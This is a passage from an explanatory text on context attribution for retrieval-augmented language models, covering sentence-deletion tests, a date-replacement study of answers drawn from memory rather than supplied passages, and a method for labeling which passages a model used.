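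The study's second measure deletes random sets of sentences and checks whether the attribution scores predict the order of the resulting probabilities. If three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0, keeping the first and third should give a higher probability than keeping the second and third. This tests more than the top of the ranking, but it favors ContextCite, which learns from random deletions of the same kind.

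Deleting larger units leaves each remaining sentence grammatical and makes it practical to test many combinations. A reader can also check a cited sentence more easily than a scattered set of words. But the result no longer shows which words mattered, and a deleted sentence can leave a "she" or a "however" with nothing to refer to. The negation problem returns if the deleted sentence is "This report was later withdrawn." Redundancy can also get worse, because several retrieved passages often state the same fact, and the model may know it from training.

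Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory rather than from the passages they are given, by changing a fact instead of deleting it. If an answer contained a date that also appeared in the passages, they replaced that date with a false one in every passage and had the model answer again. A model that repeated the false date had used the passages, while one that gave the original date had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory.

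Measured against these labels, deleting one passage at a time distinguished the two kinds of answer only weakly, scoring between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If deleting a passage has little effect, the model may not have used it, or may have got the same fact from another passage or from memory.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to use such falls to label which passages the model used. It estimates the falls with AttriBoT, a faster approximation of deleting one passage at a time, then sets negative falls to zero and divides each fall by the total. A passage counts as used if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If three deletions lower the log-probability by 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the shares are 75%, 25% and 0%, and only the first passage counts as used. Falls of 3, 1 and 0 would give the same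 labels. If any fall is positive, at least one passage will count as used, even if the model would have given the same answer without any of the passages.

Changing a fact everywhere avoids the redundancy between passages, but the result depends on the replacement value, as in other suppression tests. One model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Leaving the passage titles unchanged in an early version of the test roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of the largest model's records, the answer included both the false date and one from memory, with a note that the source seemed wrong.
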